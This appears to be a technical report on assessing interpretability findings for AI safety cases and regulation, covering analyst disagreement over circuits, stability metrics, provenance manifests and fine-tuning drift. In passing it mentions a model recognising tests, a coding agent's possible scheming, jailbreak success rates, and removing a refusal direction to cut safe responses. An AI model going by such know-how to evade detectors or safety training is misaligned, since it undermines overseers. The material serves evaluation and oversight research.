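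Interpretability findings are especially prone to equivocation, where a phrase changes meaning within an argument, because their labels are so suggestive. A provider might write "the model does not recognise the test" at the bottom of its argument to mean that a probe gave a low reading, then use the same words higher up to mean that recognition had no effect on behaviour. Every step would still look valid. Barrett and colleagues list equivocation among the fallacies that their notation can't prevent.

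Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt's objection to the method as safety engineers intend it, but AI developers may not use it that way. The practical safeguard for an assessor is to trace each claim to the raw result, and to treat any finding with no stated weight or recorded defeaters as unexamined.

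Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from the practice that earned safety cases their reputation. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write theirs when they want to deploy a finished model, and argue in effect that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and a bird-strike test is only one step in the argument for their safety.

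An interpretability finding about a finished model fits the pattern that Feakins and colleagues criticise. Findings can also come from earlier stages, as when Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's internal representations at different points in training. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Training against a detector is one such decision, and the safety case should record whether the developer trained against any of the detectors the argument later relies on.

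AI developers have begun to answer parts of this criticism. Feakins and colleagues fault a published template for supporting the claim "this system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" directly with evidence, and that is the claim Barrett and colleagues expanded into sub-claims, side-claims and defeaters. OpenAI's September guidelines moved the safety case into training, although they left out deployment. Its November account describes safety reviews from research through to external deployment. (Keeping the argument up to date as the model changes is a separate difficulty.)

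### Whether anyone understands the document

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety case no longer shows that its writers understand their system. A safety case used to be hard to write without that understanding. Now companies are under pressure to release models quickly, and AI tools can produce coherent documents that nobody in the company understands.

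They propose two additional documents. In an Understanding Basis, the developer shows that the argument is coherent, is based on evidence and fact, and agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. The developer must also identify its "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but true enough for the decision. "The model has a direction for 'this is a test'" is probably one of these. The model may represent tests in several ways, with the direction capturing only the most prominent. That could be accurate enough to roughly correct a test result but far too crude to support a guarantee, and the developer would have to explain which of the two it needs.

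The other document is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims, with evidence, to understand enough to make this decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the choice of how to frame it. For each, she must show that she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. An official who relies on the steering result might have to predict, before seeing the data, what would happen if the analysts removed a random direction of the same size. If she has no idea, she has accepted the finding on trust and should record that.

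Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, whose possible scheming is the main risk. They built on a Google DeepMind safety case that outside reviewers had already examined. The exercise led them to change both the system and the argument. They also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether they can distinguish real understanding from a well-rehearsed summary. Without such tests, the statement could end up being written by an AI tool.

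In this exercise, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also found that companies building on another developer's model, like the recruitment tool's provider, would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could include in their own. They found that frontier developers don't currently make these available. The provider can write a careful argument about its filters, instructions and human oversight, but it has no safety case from the developer to cite for the part about the inside of the model.

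## What has to be shown for a finding, and whether a second analyst would reach it

A safety case limits the harm that a wrong finding can do, but an assessor still has to judge whether the finding is right. She can ask whether the tests behind it would have exposed a mistake, and whether another competent analyst, given the same model, would have reached the same conclusion. Researchers have only recently begun to measure agreement between analysts, and the early results for circuits are poor.

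### What a single finding needs

The provider of the recruitment tool says that nine attention heads reproduce the penalty for parental leave. Nobody can test this claim, because the provider hasn't specified which applications it covers, which version of the model it describes, or how closely the heads reproduce the penalty. A testable claim includes these details: "In version 3.2, on English-language applications for retail jobs, the nine heads alone reproduce at least 80% of the drop in score caused by a parental leave entry." An assessor can then look for applications on which the claim fails.

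Because the claim is causal, the provider must also state the assumptions behind it. To isolate the nine heads, analysts overwrite the activations of the other heads. They assume that this doesn't activate a pathway in the model that is normally inactive, and that the difference between the raw scores for "invite" and "reject" reflects what recruiters will see.

The causal test should run in both directions. If analysts keep only the nine heads, most of the penalty should remain, and if they disable only those nine, most of it should disappear. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the model has a backup route, the penalty may remain when analysts disable the heads that normally produce it.

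A null baseline is the result the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. The analysts could draw 1,000 random sets of nine heads and score each set the same way. If 200 of them also reproduced 80% of the penalty, the provider's nine would not be special.

Held-out inputs are applications that the analysts didn't use to choose the heads, ideally from other employers. Counterfactual inputs change one detail at a time. The analysts could replace the parental leave with two years of illness, or move the words to a place where they don't describe a gap in employment ("drafted the company's parental leave policy"). If the heads also lower the score when the words are moved, they are responding to the words and not to the gap.

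The file also needs every analysis that the provider ran, including the failures.

Each method has its own typical mistake as well. The table pairs checks that Lan and colleagues recommend with a suitable null baseline:

| Method | Typical mistake | Check | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Assuming that the model uses the information the probe can read | Intervene on the direction and measure the change in output | The same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights |
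| Activation patching | Relying on one kind of corrupted input | Repeat with several kinds and report how much the result varies | Patches to randomly chosen components |
| Autoencoder feature | Assuming that the feature activates on every case its label covers | Measure recall, then intervene to find out whether absorption explains the missing cases | An autoencoder trained on a model with random weights |
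| Steering | Assuming that the effect carries over to unfamiliar inputs | Repeat on diverse benchmarks | Random directions of equal size |

A high score can be misleading without a baseline. If the probe for sex reaches 90% accuracy on the recruitment model and 85% on an untrained copy, most of its accuracy comes from the wording of the applications rather than from anything the model has learned.

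Lan and colleagues want such checks to be minimum requirements. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

### Assumptions that usually go unstated

Even a finding that passes these checks needs an argument linking the result to the proposed mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call this link "identification", a term from economics. Data identify a cause if, under stated assumptions, they rule out the alternatives. A validation metric, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces, measures only what changed when the analysts intervened.

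Their main example is a study of activation patching by Makelov and others. Patching along the direction that seemed to carry a feature changed the output as expected. But activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the first result didn't show which direction the model relied on. The example is disputed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) uses a related method to reproduce some earlier findings on the same task.

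The assumptions differ between methods. Analysts who patch activations assume that their circuit contains every route that matters, that the patch opens no dormant route, and that their metric measures the behaviour in question. Analysts who remove a concept from a model assume that they have removed all of it. The recruitment tool's finding about sex depends on this assumption, which would be false if the model also encodes sex in directions that the probe missed.

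The features found by an autoencoder may be just one arbitrary way of dividing up a model's activations, though researchers often assume they are the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and others in which about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A provider that submits a feature for "career break for childcare" should therefore check whether that feature also appears in an autoencoder of a different size.

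Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers to see whether researchers disclose such assumptions. One coder answered four questions about each paper:

| Question | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and state what identifies the cause? | None did both; 2 made an explicit causal claim without a basis, and 8 implied one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section; 6 in part; 4 not at all |
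| Does the paper include a falsifiability test? | None did; 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so their counts don't show how common the problem is across the field. Some of their coding also seems harsh. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and it could have failed any of these tests. But Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for that paper, presumably because the tests concern the circuit's fit and not the assumptions. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with an objection that Makelov and others raised a year later.

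A larger audit of 30 papers used two coders, who also found no dedicated section on assumptions. But they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also often disagreed, with a κ of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. (κ is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.) Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a metric in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

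The audits are weak statistical evidence, but they give an assessor reason not to expect a provider's analysts to list their assumptions unasked. Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, list the assumptions in a numbered section, address each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Authors can address an assumption by testing it, analysing how sensitive the conclusions are to it, or stating what evidence would count against it. This step is the hardest to satisfy with standard phrases. For the nine heads, the provider could report what happens to the penalty when analysts also disable the heads most likely to provide a backup route.

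### Fifteen thousand analyses of one behaviour

Even repeating a single analysis can give a different number. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that reruns interpretability research. In one case it found a circuit that overlapped with the original but scored 0.72, while the original report gave 0.66. The difference appeared in all three reruns, so a fault in the original procedure is a more likely explanation than chance.

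A second analyst is likely to make different choices from the first, even when both analysts' choices are reasonable. Psychologists study this problem with multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible version of an analysis and report how the conclusions vary. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI agents independently analysing the same data often reached opposite conclusions. Agents with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those with the most sceptical one.

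In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the method to circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads. The task was a standard test popularised by Wang and colleagues, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

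Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published software or research:

- how to score the model's connections (7 options)
- what to put in place of an activation when disabling part of the model (7)
- how to corrupt the input (4)
- which metric to use (4)
- where to set the threshold for including connections (3)
- how to word the prompts (2)
- which random sample of prompts to use (5)

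Only five of the seven replacement methods use a corrupted input, so the number of analytic specifications, or complete sets of choices, was

7 × (5 × 4 + 2) × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480

One scoring method crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a statement for the technical documentation. Each statement gave the circuit's main location in the model (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so nine claims were possible.

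If a provider and a notified body had each picked one of these 7,561 specifications at random, they would have reached different claims 73.2% of the time. Mahale calls this the flip rate. The most common claim, that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from only 41.1% of the specifications. The second most common, that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections.

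Standardising any single choice would not solve the problem. Fixing the metric, the choice that mattered most, still left a flip rate of 59.4%, and fixing any other left at least 70.1%. Circuit size mattered more than any of these choices. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Even then, two analysts would disagree more than a quarter of the time about which part of the model to name.

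### A rule for filing

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a claim is stable enough to submit. The modal share, π*, is the share of specifications that support the most common claim. An assessor sets a tolerance, α, for the share that may support something else. The provider may file the claim if

π* ≥ 1 − α

To apply the rule, a provider takes five steps:

1. It lists the analytic choices and the defensible options for each, with a citation for every option.
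2. It publishes the code that turns a result into a claim. A language model may not do this step, because its own variation would affect the result.
3. It runs the specifications and calculates π* and the flip rate.
4. It compares π* with 1 − α.
5. It reports both figures, the share of analyses that produced no claim under each option, and a breakdown of any pooled figure by groups such as circuit size.

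Suppose the recruitment tool's provider runs 20 analyses of the heads behind the parental leave penalty. In 17 of them, the heads appear to respond to gaps in employment. Two suggest that they respond to words about children, and one that they respond to the length of the work history. Then

π* = 17/20 = 0.85

flip rate = 1 − (17 × 16 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (20 × 19) = 1 − 274/380 ≈ 0.279

The claim about gaps in employment passes at α = 0.20, which requires a modal share of 0.80, and fails at α = 0.10, which requires 0.90. Two analysts who each chose one of the 20 would still disagree 28% of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much the assessor's decision relies on the finding. Mahale's results failed even at α = 0.20.

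Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which analytic choices are correct, but the provider has a lot of control over π*. In the example, the provider could add ten more random samples of prompts that all support the favoured claim. The modal share would rise to 27/30 = 0.90, and the claim would pass the stricter test without substantial new evidence. This sort of padding would be easy, because the choice of sample made almost no difference to the flip rate in Mahale's study.

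A vague claim also passes more easily. "The heads respond to something in the work history" is consistent with at least 18 of the 20 analyses, but an equality body could do little with it. The assessor should therefore settle the wording of the possible claims before the provider runs anything, and ask whether they are specific enough to affect the decision.

One analyst is also unlikely to list every defensible choice. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI analysts looked for alternative choices that would change published findings. An AI model rated the consequences as potentially serious for 55 findings, and for 41 of these only one analyst had spotted the problem. Several people should draw up the list independently, and at least one should come from outside the company.

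A provider may also run only a sample of the possible specifications to save money. If just 70% of all specifications supported the claim, at least 17 in a random sample of 20 would still support it about 11% of the time. Mahale calls the measurement cheap compared with the sweep of analyses that produced the circuit, but a provider that found its circuit with one analysis would still have to pay for the sweep.

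### How much weight the study can bear

*Explanation Multiplicity* is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and the thresholds for success before the main run, drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes, and reported results that went against his predictions. These precautions make it less likely that he picked the result he wanted, but the 7,561 analyses still may not resemble those a provider would file.

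More than half of the analyses (52.3%) yielded no claim, and that share varied widely by metric. It was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when analysts remove the circuit, and 77.9% for sufficiency, which measures how much of the behaviour the circuit produces alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for a quarter of the planned analyses but more than half of those that yielded a claim. If an analysis that yielded no claim counts as failing to support the leading claim, that claim's share falls from 41.1% to 19.6% (3,107 of 15,840).

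Mahale also chose how to map circuits to claims. He tried other boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed", and the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. A bigger limitation is that every claim concerned the location and size of a circuit. A provider could instead claim that disabling certain heads removes a penalty, and the study doesn't measure how stable such claims are.

The mixture of circuit sizes makes the 73.2% hard to interpret. The 2,067 largest circuits each had 10,000 connections, nearly a third of all the connections in the model. They all led to the same claim, which must have been the most common one, and accounted for two-thirds of its support. Without them, the most common claim would be the one about sparse circuits in the late layers. A circuit that includes almost a third of the model's connections explains little, and random circuits of that size also agree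 with one another, because they touch every component.

At the other extreme, 2,492 circuits had only ten connections. Mahale reports that the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, which is no better than guessing if being right means preferring the correct one of two names. A competent analyst would reject such circuits before considering where they lie in the model, yet they make up a third of the results.

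Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer and gives a more favourable picture. With size fixed but still part of the claim, discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5%, against 42.3% for random ones, so the methods do find something real. But that average includes the two largest sizes, at which all discovered circuits agreed. Without those two sizes, Mahale's results give a rate of about 45% for discovered circuits. The instability of circuits that a provider might file is therefore uncertain, and the study would be more useful if it had first discarded every circuit that failed to perform the task.

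Mahale has a commercial interest in the subject. The sales page of Glassbox, software that turns circuit analyses into Annex IV documentation, names him as its founder and offers a paid enterprise version. In April 2026 the page claimed that notified bodies accept the software's reports and, incorrectly, that Annex IV demands circuit-level analysis. The software's documentation more cautiously says that the output doesn't guarantee compliance. The preprint doesn't mention Glassbox. Its conclusion undercuts the product's marketing, so there is no obvious bias towards the result he reports, but a rule requiring every filing to state its π* could create demand for software that calculates it.

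Glassbox already includes a related check, which tests whether a circuit's score stays similar under four kinds of corruption. That check starts from a circuit the user has already chosen, so it can't show whether another analyst would have chosen a different one.

Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model with a different architecture, and fixed in advance what would count as success or failure. He had not run it when he released the preprint in August 2026, and he does not appear to have published a result since.

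### Whether different circuits do the same thing

A provider could answer Mahale by arguing that two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. Both circuits could then be correct descriptions of it.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They kept the task fixed but varied how common the words were in the model's training data. They ran the same discovery algorithm three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

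The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A structural comparison alone would have missed this and suggested that the model handles the two differently. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal representations between bands, which suggests that the circuits use them in the same way.

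Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two rules that relied on different components. In those models, the tests found differences in both structure and function. The tests could still miss very small effects, and they didn't cover individual features or word positions.

Mahale anticipated the objection and measured whether his circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of them, but κ was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

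That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. Circuits that perform at chance will disagree at random, whatever mechanism they came from. When two circuits are right on 95% of examples, κ depends on a few errors, which may differ for trivial reasons. Mahale does not report testing whether connections from one circuit help another, or swapping representations between circuits. Those tests revealed the common mechanism in the Pythia models.

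The two studies can both be right, because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. One discovery algorithm may return interchangeable versions of one mechanism, while other algorithms and thresholds return something else, including circuits that don't work. A provider that wants to dismiss a rival circuit as a different description of its own should have to show that the two are interchangeable.

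Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit can look far more accurate than it is when the test includes connections the discovery algorithm did not select. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of each component that sends out a selected connection, even though the algorithm selected only a few of them. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An assessor should ask whether a stated score applies to the circuit in the file or to this larger one.

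### How circuits vary with the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. Pollsters report a margin of error, but researchers who publish a circuit seldom report how much it would change with different examples.

Some of the variation arises because individual connections matter more for some inputs than for others. When researchers disabled a connection in GPT-2 small and measured the effect exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the average effect. Exact measurement is slow, so researchers usually rely on faster approximations. With one common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

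The researchers then drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of nine connections each, with eight in common, would score 8/10 = 0.8. The average over the tasks and models was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. Newly generated examples and paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with averages of 0.790 and 0.799.

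Changing the method had larger effects. The researchers tested a version of Llama with about a billion parameters on a task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. Several settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. Two of these circuits had 28 and 17 connections but shared only four. This is stronger evidence against relying on a single circuit than the comparison of Mahale's smallest and largest circuits, because these two circuits performed about equally well.

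On the task with Mary and John, other circuits in the same comparison disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs, so an assessor could reject them without considering stability. Méloux and colleagues also accept that a measure that weights important connections more heavily might reveal a stable core, as the shared connections did in the Pythia models. Some of the instability they measured might disappear with larger samples, unlike non-identifiability, where several explanations fit however much data one has.

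As a tentative minimum, they suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. A provider can run this check without listing every defensible method, so an assessor could reasonably expect it for any circuit in a file. A provider should report both this index, which measures how much the circuits overlap, and π*, which concerns the claim, because two circuits may share most of their connections and still lead to different claims, or share few and lead to the same one.

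### Agreement and truth

A high π* shows that a claim holds under different analytic choices, but the claim can still be false. Mahale's largest circuits agreed completely, but only because each contained so much of the model. If all 20 analyses of the recruitment tool rely on the same mislabelled applications, they may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

The reverse can also happen. If the two best methods support a minority claim, 18 inferior analyses will outvote them. A provider should then be able to argue for the minority claim with evidence that its preferred methods do better where researchers know the answer, but Mahale's rule doesn't allow this.

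None of these studies used a model near the size of today's commercial chatbots. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in the billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a bad sign, but two sizes don't establish a trend. A convincing test would use a commercial-scale model and a behaviour that matters to a regulator, such as a penalty for parental leave. Several teams would independently list the analyses they could defend, and they would agree on the possible claims before seeing any results. They would discard every circuit that failed to reproduce the behaviour on held-out inputs and compare the rest at similar sizes. To check the claims against a known answer, they would also need copies of the model in which researchers had trained a mechanism and confirmed it by direct intervention.

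Suppose at least 90% of the remaining analyses supported the same claim, and the claims were correct for the copies with a known mechanism. The objection that circuit findings depend on the analyst would then be much weaker for behaviours of that kind. If the claims still varied between circuits that worked equally well and were not interchangeable, the sceptics would be right about circuits. If the circuits differed but were interchangeable, providers should stop filing claims about where a behaviour is located and file claims about what happens when someone intervenes on it.

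## Whether a finding still holds after the model changes

The previous section's comparisons between analysts assumed that everyone was studying the same model. But the recruitment tool's provider might fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples, every few months. Unless someone also updates the findings, the file will soon describe a model that is no longer on sale.

### What counts as the same model

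A finding describes the exact configuration that the analysts ran, including the weights, tokenizer, system prompt and tools. The tokenizer splits text into the pieces the model reads, and a new one can move the words "parental leave" to different positions, making a patch miss them. The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text, affects the activations on every input. A tool such as web search brings in text that the analysts never tested.

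Providers often compress a model's weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4, which slightly changes the activations. The software that serves the model can also change them by formatting prompts differently or rounding numbers in another order. Most of these differences are tiny, but they can change the result for an application whose score is close to the cut-off.

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the glossary mentions versions of a model that differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safety mitigations, and Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions on the market. A provider should therefore say which version its analysts examined and how it differs from the one people use.

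### What the manifest has to fix

The manifest needs an entry for everything that could change a result:

| Part | What the manifest identifies |
|---|---|
| Model | Weights, tokenizer, system prompt, tools, precision, serving software |
| Instruments | The probe or autoencoder itself, and the layer and text position it reads |
| Data | Every prompt and input pair, the labels, and which examples the analysts held out |
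| Settings | Metric, threshold, type of corrupted input, random seeds |
| Code and environment | The commit (an exact saved state of the code), library versions, hardware |
| Results | Raw outputs of all runs, including failures, with dates and the people responsible |

The settings need this much detail because they can determine the result. Méloux and colleagues varied the circuit-finding settings on one small model and one task, and got 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

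*Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way of training models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and compares the circuits from three seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). The circuits' median overlap on the Jaccard index, which divides what two circuits share by everything found in either, ranged from 0.53 to 0.83 across four tasks. The smaller circuit usually lay almost entirely within the larger one, so the circuits differed mainly in size.

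A good record of the environment can be short. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) gives the autoencoder releases, the layer, the precision and the version of each main library in a few paragraphs. It also mentions a workaround for loading one autoencoder, because different versions of the library required different configuration formats. Without that note, someone repeating the work might be unable to load the autoencoder.

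Tsatsos (2026) published the code and results for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, but discloses that his installation script didn't fix the version of a central library. He later checked what the online service was running, but that doesn't establish which version produced the results.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whether the file contains one prompt or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash. An assessor who receives the probe can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the manifest.

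A digital signature shows who vouched for the manifest. The provider signs with a private key that only it should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a trusted service adds the date, the assessor also knows that the manifest existed by then, which helps in checking a provider's claim that it chose its analyses before seeing the results.

Hashes and signatures prove that the files haven't changed since the key holder signed the list, but not that the analysis is right, since a file of wrong labels can also have a valid hash. They also can't show that the listed code produced the listed results, or that customers are using the signed weights. Attested execution, in which the hardware signs a record of what it ran, may help with both.

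### Existing formats

Software engineers already have formats for much of this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a specification for signing models. A program hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The signed list identifies the model but does not include what analysts found inside it.

in-toto is a framework for recording how people produce software. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about one or more files, which it identifies by their hashes. Standard types of attestation cover, for instance, how a developer built a program and which tests it passed. A provider could define a new type for interpretability results, but an assessor's software could process it only if both sides used the same fields.

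A machine-learning bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, libraries and the base model. Two widely used standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, support it. CycloneDX can also record claims with evidence and counter-evidence, which comes closest to what a file of findings needs.

None of these formats has standard fields for the layer a probe reads, the autoencoder a feature number belongs to, the null baseline, or the code used to derive a claim from a circuit. A provider could put all of this in custom fields, but researchers and assessors have not agreed on which fields to require.

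### Tracing claims to their sources

Lan and colleagues propose "source-based auditing", which tracks the assumptions, experiments and other claims that each claim depends on. One way to implement this is a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each item to everything that relies on it. Part of the recruitment tool's graph could look like this:

applications → labels for sex → probe → removal test → "scores hardly depend on sex"

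weights → probe, removal test, patching test, invitation rates

When the hash of an item changes, a program follows the arrows and marks for review every result and claim it reaches. If the provider corrects some labels, the program marks the probe, the removal test and the claim about sex, but not the claim about the nine attention heads, which doesn't depend on those labels.

The graph is less helpful when the weights change, because nearly every finding depends on them. It can only show which claims might be affected. It also leaves out any dependency that nobody recorded, so the assumptions discussed in the previous section, such as the absence of a backup route, should have their own entries.

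### Whether probes survive fine-tuning

Researchers have tested whether tools and findings from one version of a model work on another. Probes have done well in these tests. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its model: the developer's chat version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 reasoning model.

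He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. On requests of the kind used for training, the probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and moving to a successor changed the AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. On requests from other sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes kept working even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. A simple model shows why the rotation did so little harm. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with means d widths apart, then

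AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the two groups also form round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation d. For 30°, that share is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes on the distilled models kept even more than this formula predicts, between 88% and 98% of the separation.

A provider that carries a probe over to a changed model has to reset the probe's threshold, even if the AUC is stable. On the original models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous when run at the default threshold. On the distilled models, the same probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% at that threshold. They still ranked requests about as well as before, but their scores had shifted.

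A probe trained on one model does not always work on another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports moving probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but the researchers had to retrain them for those about code and language.

The result on rotation also doesn't extend to findings that depend on removing a direction. Suppose the recruitment tool represents sex along a single direction, and fine-tuning rotates it by 30°. The old probe still picks up cos 30° ≈ 87% of the signal. But removing the old direction leaves sin 30° = 50% of the signal in the model, where later layers can use it. The removal test may then show almost no effect even if the new version relies heavily on sex. For findings of this kind, the provider has to train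 a new probe before repeating the test.

### Autoencoder features and circuits

The set of features an autoencoder learns can still apply after fine-tuning, while the list of relevant features changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on base models from three families and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variation that the autoencoders failed to reproduce rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points, and most of the rise came from switching to chat data rather than from changing the model.

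They then looked for the features behind refusals in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. For both the base model and the chat model, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests, and only five features appeared on both lists. Removing a refusal direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. A provider that kept its old list of refusal features after chat training would therefore be monitoring mostly the wrong features.

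Fine-tuning can also weaken features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning training repurposed features the models shared with the base model and suppressed some that only the base model used. An alarm based on a suppressed feature would stay silent even if the model still behaved in the way the alarm was meant to detect.

An autoencoder's overall reconstruction score isn't enough to show whether its individual features still hold after the model changes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports that reconstruction got worse as a Gemma model was repeatedly retrained, especially in deeper layers, but tests of individual features showed no matching pattern. In one test, the middle layer was damaged most and the early layer stayed largely stable. In another, the effect was harmful in some rounds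 and beneficial in others. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on the new model helped in some cases and hurt in others.

When a model is fine-tuned, its circuits tend to keep their components but change how these are connected. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked circuits in a model with 1.4 billion parameters during fine-tuning on mathematical tasks. On three of the tasks, the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. The model did badly on the chosen tasks at first. Earlier studies used tasks that models could already do, and found that circuits mostly just gained components. A circuit is therefore probably at greater risk of becoming outdated when the update teaches the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

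The method of fine-tuning also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests by three methods: imitating good answers, imitating answers that include safety reasoning, and learning to prefer one answer over another. They tested the resulting models on 2,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), which succeeded 35.3% of the time against one version of Qwen3-8B and 36.6% against another. The two versions' refusal directions were different throughout the network, and the first version refused 62.4% of harmless prompts while the second refused 24.0%. Similar scores on one benchmark are therefore no reason to assume that a finding about one version holds for another.

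Analysts should measure how much a circuit varies between runs on the same version of a model before concluding that an update has changed it. If the circuits from two runs on version 3.2 of the recruitment tool have a Jaccard index of only 0.6, the same overlap between versions 3.2 and 3.3 is no evidence that the circuit changed. It is also poor evidence that the circuit stayed the same, because the method is too noisy to detect a modest difference.

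### One update, worked through

Version 3.2 of the recruitment tool has seen mostly retail applications, so the provider fine-tunes it on 30,000 applications for nursing jobs and calls the result version 3.3. The tokenizer, system prompt and serving software stay the same. The dependency graph marks every claim that relies on the weights, and the provider makes a first decision about each claim in the file:

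| Claim about the tool | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The keyword filter outside the model ignores names | Still valid | The filter's code has the same hash |
| The 2,000 test applications have correct labels for sex | Still valid | The labels don't depend on the model |
| Removing the direction for sex changes scores by less than 1% | Re-run | The direction may have rotated |
| Nine heads reproduce at least 80% of the penalty for parental leave | Re-run | The weights have changed |
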